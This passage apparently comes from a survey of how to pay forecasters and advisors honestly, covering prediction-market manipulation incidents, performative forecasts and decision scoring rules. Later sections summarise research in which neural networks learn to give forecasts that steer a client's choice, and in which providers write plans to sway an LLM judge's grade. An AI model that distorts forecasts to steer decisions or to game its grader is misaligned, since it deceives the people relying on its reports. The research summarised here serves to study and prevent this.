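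The price in this model is still a sensible estimate because it reflects the manipulation. A company could therefore check its market's record, find it accurate, and not notice that employees had been delaying projects. Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that each trader takes the price as given, which they admit may be unrealistic. They do so to leave out price manipulation, in which someone trades to influence a decision that depends on the price. For example, a manager might buy contracts on her own project's success so that her superiors don't cancel it.

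Ottaviani and Sørensen left the measurement of outcome manipulation to later research. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, lists traders with ulterior motives among the difficulties that such markets face, along with weak incentives and small numbers of traders. Weak incentives probably discourage outcome manipulation, since few people would delay a product launch to win a small prize.

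In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied what they call principal-aligned payment schemes, which give forecasters no reason to harm the client. They were concerned that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that an in-house market on a product's release may encourage sabotage. For one forecaster and one yes-or-no event, a bonus for the outcome the client wants can solve the problem. Suppose a company pays an engineer $100, minus $100 times her Brier penalty, for forecasting whether a product will ship on time. If she believes the chance is 0.5 and reports that, she expects $75. She could sabotage the product to lower the chance to 0.1, report 0.1 and expect $91. If the company also pays her $100 when the product ships on time, sabotage lowers her expected pay from $125 to $101.

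The engineer's forecast doesn't affect the bonus, so she still does best to report what she believes. To rule out sabotage whatever the product's initial chance of success, the bonus has to be at least as large as the biggest possible penalty for a bad forecast. Combining accuracy pay with results pay in this way becomes expensive when many people forecast. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned scheme costs, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. The bonus example suggests why. Any one of 50 engineers might be able to ruin the product, so each needs a $100 stake in its success, whereas an ordinary scheme could divide a fixed budget among them. The company could instead ban people who work on the product from betting on it, but they often know the most about it.

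### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Public markets have grown quickly, and some of their contracts depend on events that one person can easily control. At the end of a quarterly earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, recited the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of the two largest prediction platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, had about $84,000 at stake on which words speakers would use during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). In terms of the earlier calculation, Armstrong could raise the chance of each word to 1 at almost no cost, so nobody could expect to protect such a market by making manipulation expensive.

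Even bets on the weather may be open to tampering, because a contract on the temperature in Paris pays according to the reading of one thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) reports that Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected jumps in that reading in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month. Technicians from the French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station, and the service filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with a data-processing system.

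NPR (2026) reported that a trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause for the temperature spike. People on online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. As of 23 April, the authorities were still investigating, and Polymarket had not answered questions from the press. If someone did heat the sensor, they changed only the measurement, not the weather, but the contract would still pay. A comparison with another sensor in Paris made the spike obvious, which suggests that a contract on the average of several stations would be harder to manipulate.

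Polymarket also offers contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Researchers from Stanford University and Singapore Management University found unusual trading in bitcoin itself when these contracts settled. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, describes this as localised price manipulation for an unfair advantage. If bitcoin is trading close to its opening price near the end of the five minutes, a very small movement can decide the whole contract, according to the research firm Four Pillars. A trader who holds contracts can then buy or sell bitcoin to tip the result. The evidence comes from patterns in the data, so it is less direct than a confession or a damaged sensor, but the timing is hard to explain in other ways.

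In August 2026 Polymarket switched to an average price over time for settling contracts on seven cryptocurrencies (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). The change makes manipulation more expensive. Suppose bitcoin is $2 below the level a trader needs. Under the old method, he only had to push the price up by $2 at the final moment. If the contract settles on the average over the last minute, he has to push the price up by about $120 for the final second, or hold it up by $2 for the full minute while other people sell to him.

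Insider trading is a different problem from changing the event, although news reports often discuss the two together. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts predicting the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A soldier who bets on a raid he has heard about takes money from other traders and may give away a secret, but the raid would happen without his bet, and his trades move the price towards the truth. Someone who heats a thermometer to win a bet on the temperature also makes the price accurate in the end, but only by changing the reading that everyone else was trying to predict.

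American law also treats trading on private information differently from influencing the event. In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, the lawyers Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "informational risk" that a trader uses confidential knowledge from the "structural risk" that a trader can influence the event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, bans fraud and deception under its Rule 180.1. Having private information is not fraud under this rule, and using it is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A trader who tries to influence the event can also face legal liability or criminal conviction. Some platforms ban more than the law does. An advisory committee to the CFTC discussed manipulation and market surveillance at its first meeting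 in August 2026.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecaster can influence an event without touching a sensor or making a trade. Forecasts of high inflation can lead people to buy goods before prices rise, which itself raises prices. If a forecaster is almost sure that a candidate will win an election, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. Economists call such forecasts performative. Let f(q) be the true chance of an event once a forecaster has published the probability q. A correct performative forecast is one that is still right after people have reacted to it, so that

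f(q) = q.

Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of f. Herbert Simon wrote in 1954 about whether anyone could publish a correct election forecast, given that voters would react to it.

Credit ratings can affect the defaults they predict. If an agency says that a company is likely to default, lenders charge the company more or refuse to lend, and default becomes more likely. Suppose that when the agency publishes a default probability of q, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. If it publishes 0, lenders relax and the chance of default is 0.2. If it publishes 1, many stop lending and the chance is 0.8. The only correct forecast is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

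Now suppose that someone pays the agency's analyst by Brier's rule. Real agencies publish letter grades and nobody pays them this way, but the example shows what accuracy pay would encourage. With p = 0.2 + 0.6q, the analyst's expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q².

The expected penalty is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.20 at both q = 0 and q = 1. The one correct forecast therefore has the worst expected score. If the analyst publishes 1, the forecast is 20 percentage points too high, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. But publishing 1 also makes the company's fate easier to predict, which reduces the unavoidable part of the penalty, p(1 − p), from 0.25 to 0.16. Publishing 0 would give the analyst the same expected score, though the company and its employees would much prefer it.

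Exaggeration improves the score this much because lenders react strongly to the forecast. When the correct forecast is 0.5 and a 10-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by less than 5 points, the correct forecast has the best score. When the correct forecast is not 0.5, exaggeration can still help even if lenders react weakly. Suppose the true chance is 0.56 + 0.2q, where q is the published forecast. The correct forecast is then 0.7, and a 10-point change moves the chance by only 2 points. The analyst gets the best expected score by publishing about 0.77, which makes the chance about 0.71. This lowers the expected penalty only from 0.210 to 0.207, so an analyst with even a slight dislike of lying might publish the correct forecast instead.

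Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only correct forecast doesn't have the best expected score, even when changing the forecast shifts the event's probability by a smaller amount. If the function f from forecast to resulting probability is chosen at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct unless it is extreme. Under Brier's rule for a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most half the slope of f, so a slope of 0.2 limits the gap to 10 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence, the average error was 0.10, measured as the distance between the two sets of probabilities. These are toy settings, and they don't show how much influence real forecasters have.

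There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability q of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. Under Brier's rule, the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty, 0.09, even though one of them comes with a bank run nine times out of ten. An incorrect forecast does better still. If the newspaper reports that a run is certain, the chance rises to 0.946 and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore announce the run and help to cause it.

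Epidemic forecasts are often self-defeating. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases can lead governments to introduce social distancing or vaccination, which prevents many of those cases. Sometimes this leaves the forecaster with no correct answer. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers introduce distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. A forecast of 0.9 therefore leads to no wave, a forecast of 0.3 leads to a wave, and every other possible forecast is wrong too. This can happen because the actual chance of a wave drops from one to zero as the forecast rises above one half. If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, a correct forecast always exists.

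Results pay and accuracy pay give very different incentives when a forecast can change the event. Suppose the chance of a large wave of cases is 0.9 − 0.6q, where q is the published forecast, because people take more precautions after a louder warning. The correct forecast is about 0.56. Under Brier's rule, the forecaster does best by publishing about 0.55, which is almost honest. A forecaster paid for keeping the number of cases down would publish 1, because that reduces the chance to 0.3. Under accuracy pay, that warning has an expected penalty of 0.70, even if it saves lives. The formula leaves out that a public that hears the loudest possible warning every winter will eventually stop reacting to it.

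### Paying public forecasters to be honest

One approach is a better proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, a client who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as she likes to a correct one. They use rules whose expected-reward curve steepens exponentially. In the credit-rating example, a curve with slope e^(60q) would lead the analyst to publish 0.525, and the true chance of default would then be 0.515.

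The stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the chance of the event. With the slope e^(60q), a small misreport costs the forecaster about 22,000 times as much when the chance is two-thirds as when it is one half. A client would have to offer a human forecaster either a fortune at two-thirds or almost nothing at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps errors this small has this defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the error the client must accept grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

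They also consider forecasters who don't take their own influence into account. Suppose the credit analyst publishes 0.9, sees that the chance of default is now 0.74, and publishes 0.74 without considering how the new forecast will change that chance. If the analyst keeps doing this, the forecasts go to 0.64, 0.59 and 0.55, and approach 0.5. Where there are several correct forecasts, the starting point determines which one the process reaches. In the bank-run example, a newspaper's forecast drifts down to 0.1 if it starts at 0.5, and up to 0.9 if it starts at 0.7. Prediction markets can lead to a similar result. If each trader has only a small weight in the market, nobody gains much by moving the price to change the event, and the equilibrium price is close to a correct forecast. This argument doesn't apply to a trader with a large position, or to one who can reach the thermometer.

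Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes auditing forecasters. For example, a client might subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported a figure. In Chan's model, the chance that an audit catches a misreport rises with the distance between the forecast and the probability that would have held without it, and a forecaster who is caught pays a fine. Adding audits to a strictly proper scoring rule reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. In the example where the correct forecast is 0.7 and the analyst prefers 0.77, an expected fine of 5 times the squared misreport brings the forecast down to about 0.707. No finite fine brings it to 0.7, because a tiny exaggeration still gains more in score than it costs in fines.

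Chan proposes replacing the score with a flat fee and fining forecasters who fail an audit. The forecast then affects the forecaster's pay only through the fine, which is lowest for an honest report. This is process pay, since the auditor judges the report without using the result. It depends on an auditor who can tell a bad forecast from a good one, and Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the truth. The model also assumes that the forecaster already knows the probability, so it includes no incentive to do research. Chan adds that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithmic system.

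It is also unclear which probability an honest forecaster should report. Chan asks for the probability that would have held if nobody had published a forecast. In one of the paper's models, an extreme forecast moves the chance closer to one half, as when confident voters stay at home. If the original chance is 0.8, a forecaster who publishes 0.8 passes the audit, but publishing it lowers the true chance to about 0.69. Someone who used the published figure to make a decision would overestimate the chance.

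Boeken and colleagues first suggest asking instead for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In their epidemic example, the forecaster could say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true whatever policy makers decide. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for different levels of future pollution. Other researchers avoided the problem in Germany and Poland by forecasting Covid-19 over periods too short for new public health measures to make much difference.

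A conditional forecast solves the problem only if the condition accounts for every way the forecast affects the event. For example, if the forecast leads people to stay at home without waiting for the government, it changes the number of cases even when the policy is fixed. Boeken and colleagues prove that when the client knows only which things can cause which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every causal path from the forecast to the event.

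Even then, proper scoring rules can fail, because only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be scored. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A, and every driver then takes Route B. The forecaster gets a good score for Route B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false. An expert can steer a single client who follows their advice in the same way.

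Boeken and colleagues go further and prove that, if the client doesn't know how people will react to a forecast, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee a correct forecast even for the condition that comes about, except trivial rules such as a constant payment. Their proof uses a case where an honest forecast leads to an unpredictable situation and a slightly false one leads to a predictable one. For instance, suppose the chance of a wave is 0.5 without distancing and 0.1 with it, and the authorities introduce distancing only if the forecaster gives the chance with distancing as 0.2 instead of 0.1. An honest forecaster then expects a Brier penalty of 0.25, while one who says 0.2 expects 0.10. The theorem shows that a client can't rule out lying by her choice of scoring rule alone, but it doesn't show that forecasters will usually lie, since few governments behave like this.

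Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the client, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a health authority scores public welfare from 0 to 1 and expects 0.7 with distancing and 0.4 without. If the accuracy bonus is never more than 0.2, a forecaster who talks the authority out of distancing loses 0.3 on average and can gain at most 0.2 from the bonus. The bonus gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate about the policy the authority adopts, but not about the one it rejects.

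This scheme requires the condition to account for the whole effect of the forecast, as before. The authority must choose whichever policy looks best according to the forecast, and it must be able to measure public welfare and pay the forecaster by it. It must also know in advance that its options differ by at least some minimum amount, so that it can keep the accuracy bonus below that amount. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this last assumption is reasonable for choices such as whether to perform a risky operation.

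Their other remedy removes the part of the expected score that the forecaster can manipulate, which under Brier's rule is p(1 − p). If the client could charge only for the rest, (q − p)², the credit analyst's expected penalty would be 0.16(q − 0.5)², which is zero at the correct forecast and 0.04 at either extreme. The client doesn't know p, but she can estimate this quantity from repeated outcomes. If the event happens in a share s of n independent cases, she charges

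(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

This charge averages exactly (q − p)², even when n is only 2. Suppose q and p are both 0.5 and there are two cases. Half the time the cases turn out the same way and the forecaster pays 0.25, and half the time they differ and the forecaster receives 0.25, so the average charge is zero, which equals (q − p)².

This remedy requires that a correct forecast exists, but the client doesn't need to know how people react to the forecast or make sure that a condition accounts for its whole influence. She does need at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and under each condition if the forecast is conditional. An election or a pandemic can't provide them because it happens only once. Credit ratings come closer, because an agency gives the same grade to many companies, but companies tend to default together in recessions, so their outcomes are not independent.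 The formula also gives all correct forecasts the same expected pay. The newspaper's forecaster would be right whether the published chance of a bank run was 10% or 90%, and would expect to earn the same amount either way.

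## Experts whose advice the client follows

Suppose the baker could open her second shop on the square or by the station, but can't afford both. She asks her advisor how likely the shop is to make a profit at each site, opens at the one he rates higher, and pays him a year later for accuracy. Because his forecasts decide where the shop opens, he has a reason to lie, even though he has no bet on either site and no way to interfere with the shop.

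The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed this out in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats. The true chance of a profit is 0.5 on the square and 0.25 by the station. Suppose the baker pays 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what happened, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. If he is honest, she opens on the square and he expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If he instead puts the square at 0.2 and is honest about the station, she opens by the station and he expects

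1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The advisor earns more by halving the baker's chance of a profit. Like the credit analyst in the previous section, he expects a better score when the event is easier to predict, and a shop that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with even odds. Nobody can check his lie about the square, because no shop opened there. His forecast for the station was honest, and if the baker reviewed many such decisions, his record would look excellent.

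Switching to another symmetric rule, one that treats success and failure alike, doesn't help. The expected reward under such a rule is the same whether the chance of success is p or 1 − p. If the expected-reward curve is strictly convex, it is lowest at 0.5, so the advisor always prefers a site with a 25% chance of success to one with a 50% chance. Othman and Sandholm proved that when a client takes the option that looks best, no symmetric rule can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it.

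Markets have a related problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the client takes the option with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels all trades on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. Traders earn the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast. If the last trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the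 company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic rule.

This trader steers the company towards the option whose market forecast was wrong, which may not be the more predictable option. The trader loses no money on the false forecast for wind because the organiser cancels that market, which is why *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this manipulation costless after the event.

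### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payment rules lead an expert to recommend the best option and forecast its results honestly. They begin with a rule that fails, in which the client follows the expert's recommendation and scores his forecast for that option by a version of Brier's rule that pays 1 for a perfect forecast. Suppose the best option leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another option always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast for the best option earns 1/m on average, or 0.1 with ten outcomes. The expert recommends the bad option instead, because an honest forecast for it always earns him 1.

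They prove that if a rule always leads to the best recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended option, its expected value to the client. Suppose two options have the same expected value, but the expert expects to earn more from the first, perhaps because it is more predictable. If the first option becomes very slightly worse, his expected pay hardly changes, so he still recommends it, and his advice is now wrong. To prevent this, the rule has to pay him the same for any two options of equal expected value, even if they differ in other ways.

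All the remaining rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. If the baker gives her advisor a tenth of the profit, he wants her to choose the better site, but she doesn't find out how good he thinks it is. She can find out by selling him shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays 100 if the shop makes a profit, and she charges 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on. If she opens on the square, he thinks the chance of a profit is 0.5, so each share is worth 50 to him. He buys 50 of them for 1,275 and expects to get back 2,500, a gain of 1,225. If she opens by the station, he buys only 25 and expects to gain 300. He therefore recommends the square, and she can tell from the number he buys that he puts the chance at about 0.5. He loses 1,275 if the shop fails, so an advisor with limited liability would need a flat fee to cover the loss.

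The baker learns the advisor's whole forecast here because it is a single probability, but with more possible outcomes she would miss part of it. An expected profit of 50,000 could mean a steady 50,000 or even odds of earning 150,000 and losing 50,000. An advisor who holds shares has no reason to tell her which. If such a loss would ruin her, shares in the money profit could also lead to the wrong recommendation. The shares should instead pay according to what each outcome is worth to her, but Hudson objects that clients often find this hard to specify. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what the client values or her ability to report it honestly.

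Results pay therefore gets the client the right recommendation without the detail, while accuracy pay provides the detail but can lead the expert to recommend the wrong option. The scheme of Boeken and colleagues in the previous section, which adds a small accuracy bonus to results pay, avoids this trade-off only if the options differ in value by at least a known amount. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem applies to clients who can't rule out a close decision. Even these clients can safely use accuracy pay for facts that the recommendation doesn't influence, such as the findings of a private survey the client has already carried out.

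The theorem also limits what a client can do with several experts. If any of them might hold information that changes the decision, none may profit from the project's failure, so the client has to stop them from betting against it. She also can't pay them by how much they change her mind, as a prediction market does. If two experts' evidence implies the same expected values, they must expect the same pay, even if one overturns her plans and the other changes nothing. At best, she can give more shares to experts whose information she would have paid more for in advance. But if one expert's recommendation is certain to determine her decision, she can pay another for accuracy alone, because the second can't affect her choice.

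### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The client can make every forecast checkable by sometimes taking an option that looks worse. Suppose the baker opens at the better-rated site with probability 0.95 and at the other with probability 0.05, and divides the advisor's score by the probability of the site she ends up with. If the better-rated site is the square, he expects

0.95 × (score for the square ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the station ÷ 0.05).

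The probabilities cancel, so his expected reward is the sum of the two scores, whichever site his forecasts favour. Under Brier's rule, written as a reward, honest forecasts give him an expected 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625. Forecasting 0.2 for the square now lowers his expected reward by 0.09, with no offsetting gain.

Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students neglect questions they know are less likely to count. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the less likely ones more heavily.

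Random choice gives the client a full forecast for every option, and it works in markets as well as with a single expert. It lowers the baker's chance of a profit only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4875. But Chen and colleagues prove that every option needs some chance of selection, including any that would be disastrous. The client can make that chance as small as she likes, but if it is one in a thousand, she has to multiply the expert's score by 1,000 when the option comes up. She also has to follow the draw even after she has learned that the station is a poor site. She would rather ignore it at that point, and an expert who expects her to do so has no reason to be honest about the site. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way takes enormous amounts of data if some actions are very rare.

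### Experts who care about the decision

So far the expert has cared only about the pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. The mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather, and she will see whether it rains either way, so she can check every forecast. The only difficulty is the forecaster's stake in her decision.

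For example, suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.4, the kickback is worth 200 to the forecaster, and she pays him 1,000 minus 1,000 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 expects 790 from an honest report. If he reports 0.4, he expects only 780 from the mayor but also gets the kickback, for a total of 980. Under Boutilier's solution, the mayor deducts 200 from his pay whenever she books the hall. He then expects 790 from reporting 0.3 and 780 from reporting 0.4. Boutilier proves that every rule that works has this form, an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

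The mayor doesn't have to reveal how she will decide, as long as she promises to make the right deduction afterwards. But she has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. She may also have to pay him enough that he doesn't stay silent and hope she books the hall anyway. In general, this payment can need to be as large as the biggest difference the decision could make to the expert, so the method suits experts whose stake is small or whose interests largely match the client's.

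Small errors in estimating the stake do limited damage. If the mayor deducts 190 instead of 200, the forecaster still gains 10 from a booking. Misreporting by 0.1 costs him 10, so he will lie only if he puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.4. A wrong choice harms the mayor least in this range, because the park and the hall are almost equally good near her threshold.

Random choice doesn't solve this problem, as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out. Dividing the score by a probability cancels the decision's effect on the score, but the forecaster still collects the kickback when the mayor books the hall. A client can also give the forecaster a stake in the decision herself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who pays for accuracy and uses the same report to decide what to approve. A company does this if it rewards managers for accurate forecasts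 but funds only projects with a forecast chance of success above 60%. A manager whose honest forecast is 58% has a reason to say 61%. The paper concludes that the approval rule that is best for the principal destroys the incentive for honesty.

### Scoring against something the advice cannot change

Another approach is to score the expert on an outcome that his report doesn't affect. The baker could ask her advisor to forecast next month's takings at an existing café near each site. She can check both forecasts wherever she opens, so he gains nothing by steering her. She could also pay him according to how well the café near his recommended site does, whether or not she takes his advice. The drawback is that he will spend his time studying the coffee trade, and she will learn about her own shop only to the extent that cafés and bakeries do well in the same places.

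*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) states that such a measure works only if the expert's report does not change the probabilities of what the client scores the report against. This condition fails whenever a client always follows the advice and sees only the result of the option she took. It can also fail, less obviously, when the expert influences the person or system that decides how well things went.

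Della Penna mainly discusses paid advice that language models read and judge. For example, a company that wants to move its computer system to a new provider might receive plans from several. If a single model reads the plans, picks one, judges whether the work succeeded and sets the payment, a provider can write its plan to influence its own grade. Della Penna would let the choice of provider draw on anything in the plans, but would base the grade on evidence that the provider didn't write, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

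This separation will rarely be perfect, so Della Penna calculates how much a report's influence on the verdict can weaken the incentive for honesty. Suppose a report can change the probability of any verdict by at most ε, and the payment can vary by at most L. The advantage of honest advice then falls by at most 2Lε. If the payment ranges from 0 to 1,000 and a report can move the verdict's probability by 3 percentage points, the loss is at most 60, so honesty still pays better if its original advantage was more than 60. Half of this limit comes from experts shifting their own grade, and half from experts telling a biased judge what the judge prefers to hear. Larger payments can outweigh an expert's outside interest in the decision, but they don't help when the expert can influence the judge, because they raise the rewards for honesty and manipulation in the same proportion.

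### Two experts against each other

Hudson shows that a client can pay two equally informed experts for accuracy and still take the best option every time. Each expert forecasts the result of every option. The client judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts and takes the one that looks best. Once the result is known, she pays each expert his accuracy score for that option minus the other expert's.

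In the baker's case, suppose both advisors know that the chances are 0.5 at the square and 0.25 at the station. If one of them puts the square at 0.2, the other's honest forecast of 0.5 persuades her to open there, and the liar expects to lose about 0.10 under the logarithmic rule. If both put the square at 0.2, she opens by the station and they both earn nothing. But either could gain about 0.10 by switching to an honest forecast, so the shared lie is unstable. An advisor who instead overstates the station's chance as 0.6 gets the shop opened there, but expects to lose about 0.11 to an honest rival. Steering her towards the predictable site no longer benefits an advisor, because it raises both advisors' scores by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged.

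Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The client doesn't have to specify what each outcome is worth to her, as she would with shares, because she reads the forecasts and chooses. But she does have to hire two experts and pay them a fixed fee, since honest experts score zero on average. Experts have no reason to lie about the options she rejects, but they have no strict incentive to be accurate about them either, although a rival can exploit a very large error. If she wants reliable forecasts for those options, she can sometimes choose at random, and with two experts she can restrict the random choice to options she would be willing to take.

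The main weakness is the assumption that both experts know the same things. An expert who knows more than his rival expects to win most on the options the rival is most wrong about, so he would like the client to choose one of those. The trader who lied about wind was in this position. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work and suggests that it matters less when both experts are copies of one AI model.

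Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked good according to the forecasts. Training took account of how each forecast changed the client's choice, so the networks could learn to manipulate that choice. In one version of zero-sum training, a network competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In another, it competed against a slightly different forecast that it produced with some of its connections randomly switched off.

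The networks without zero-sum training became the most accurate on the actions the client took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the client's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because a network gained more from discouraging an action when its forecast for that action was worse. With either version of zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the client's results kept improving.

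In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as training where forecasts didn't influence the choice. Competing against a different forecast removed the manipulation faster and left the client better off. Hudson suspects this is because the client tried a wider range of actions during training. The results held up under several changes to the setup, but Hudson has not tested the method on real decisions.

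### Paying a second expert to find what the first left out

An honest forecast can still mislead if it leaves out something important. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software:

| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
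| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45, so the company should keep the old software. Suppose an expert reports only the chances of success and failure, which are 0.70 and 0.30 for the old software and 0.75 and 0.25 for the new. If the company treats the outcomes within each group as equally likely, it values the old software at 7.4 and the new at 7.75, and it makes the wrong choice even though the expert's numbers were correct. A report that separates minor from major failures is enough to prevent this mistake, and the company doesn't need to know how often the software would exceed its target.

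Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably get a single expert to write a short report that leaves out nothing important, unless the client can specify in advance how she will decide. To get a short report when no detail would change her mind, she has to pay the most for the shortest one. But she can't tell these cases from the ones where details matter, so the expert will give the shortest report in those cases too.

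With two experts, the client can pay the second to look for omissions. The first expert decides which outcomes to group together, and the second may split the groups further. Each expert earns more if their own report is simpler. If the second expert's extra detail changes the client's decision, the first pays the second a large penalty. Let S₁ and S₂ be scores between 0 and 1 for the simplicity of the two reports. The first expert receives 2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the decision changes, and the second receives the negative of that total.

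Suppose a report scores 0.75 for simplicity if it sorts the outcomes into two groups, 0.5 if it uses three and 0.25 if it lists all four outcomes separately. If the first expert reports only success and failure, the second separates minor from major failures, the company changes its mind, and the first expert scores −3. If the first expert separates them at the start, the second can't change the decision and does best by repeating the report, so the first scores 0.5. Listing all four outcomes would earn the first only 0.25. The first expert therefore gives the shortest report that no further detail would overturn. The second expert then loses 0.5, so the company has to pay a fee for the second opinion even when it finds nothing wrong.

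An even shorter report can sometimes lead to the right decision. If the expert told the company nothing, the two programs would look equally good and the company would correctly keep the old one by default. The second expert could overturn that decision by reporting only success and failure. Hudson and colleagues therefore describe another version in which the first expert may reply. If the reply changes the decision back, the second expert pays the penalty instead. This version produces the shortest report that leads to the decision the company would make with full information, but it no longer guarantees that partial further detail wouldn't change the company's mind.

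Hudson and colleagues tested the second-opinion scheme by training a model to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a separate judge model. After 400 training steps, the first model revealed an average of about 35 of the image's 784 pixels, and the judge still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. In one run, the first model learned to reveal more pixels, then cut too many and lost important information, and then corrected this as the second opinions exposed what was missing.

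In a more practical experiment, a language model saw two solutions to a programming problem and proposed tests to help a weaker model, which couldn't see the code, decide which solution was better. When the researchers just asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it gave nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on brevity and relevance, it gave just under two, but the weaker model made more mistakes. Explaining one of the two payment schemes and asking Claude to maximise its score led to better judgements from fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. The researchers ran only the first move of the game, so this shows that the schemes work well as instructions but doesn't show that a second expert kept the first one honest.

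They also trained eight open models with rewards from repeated second opinions. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. The mid-sized models improved the most. The smallest proposed many more tests than before, apparently because the task was too hard for it, and the largest improved little. In all these experiments the same model played both experts, so neither knew anything the other didn't, which is seldom true of human advisors.

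## Fund managers paid a share of profits

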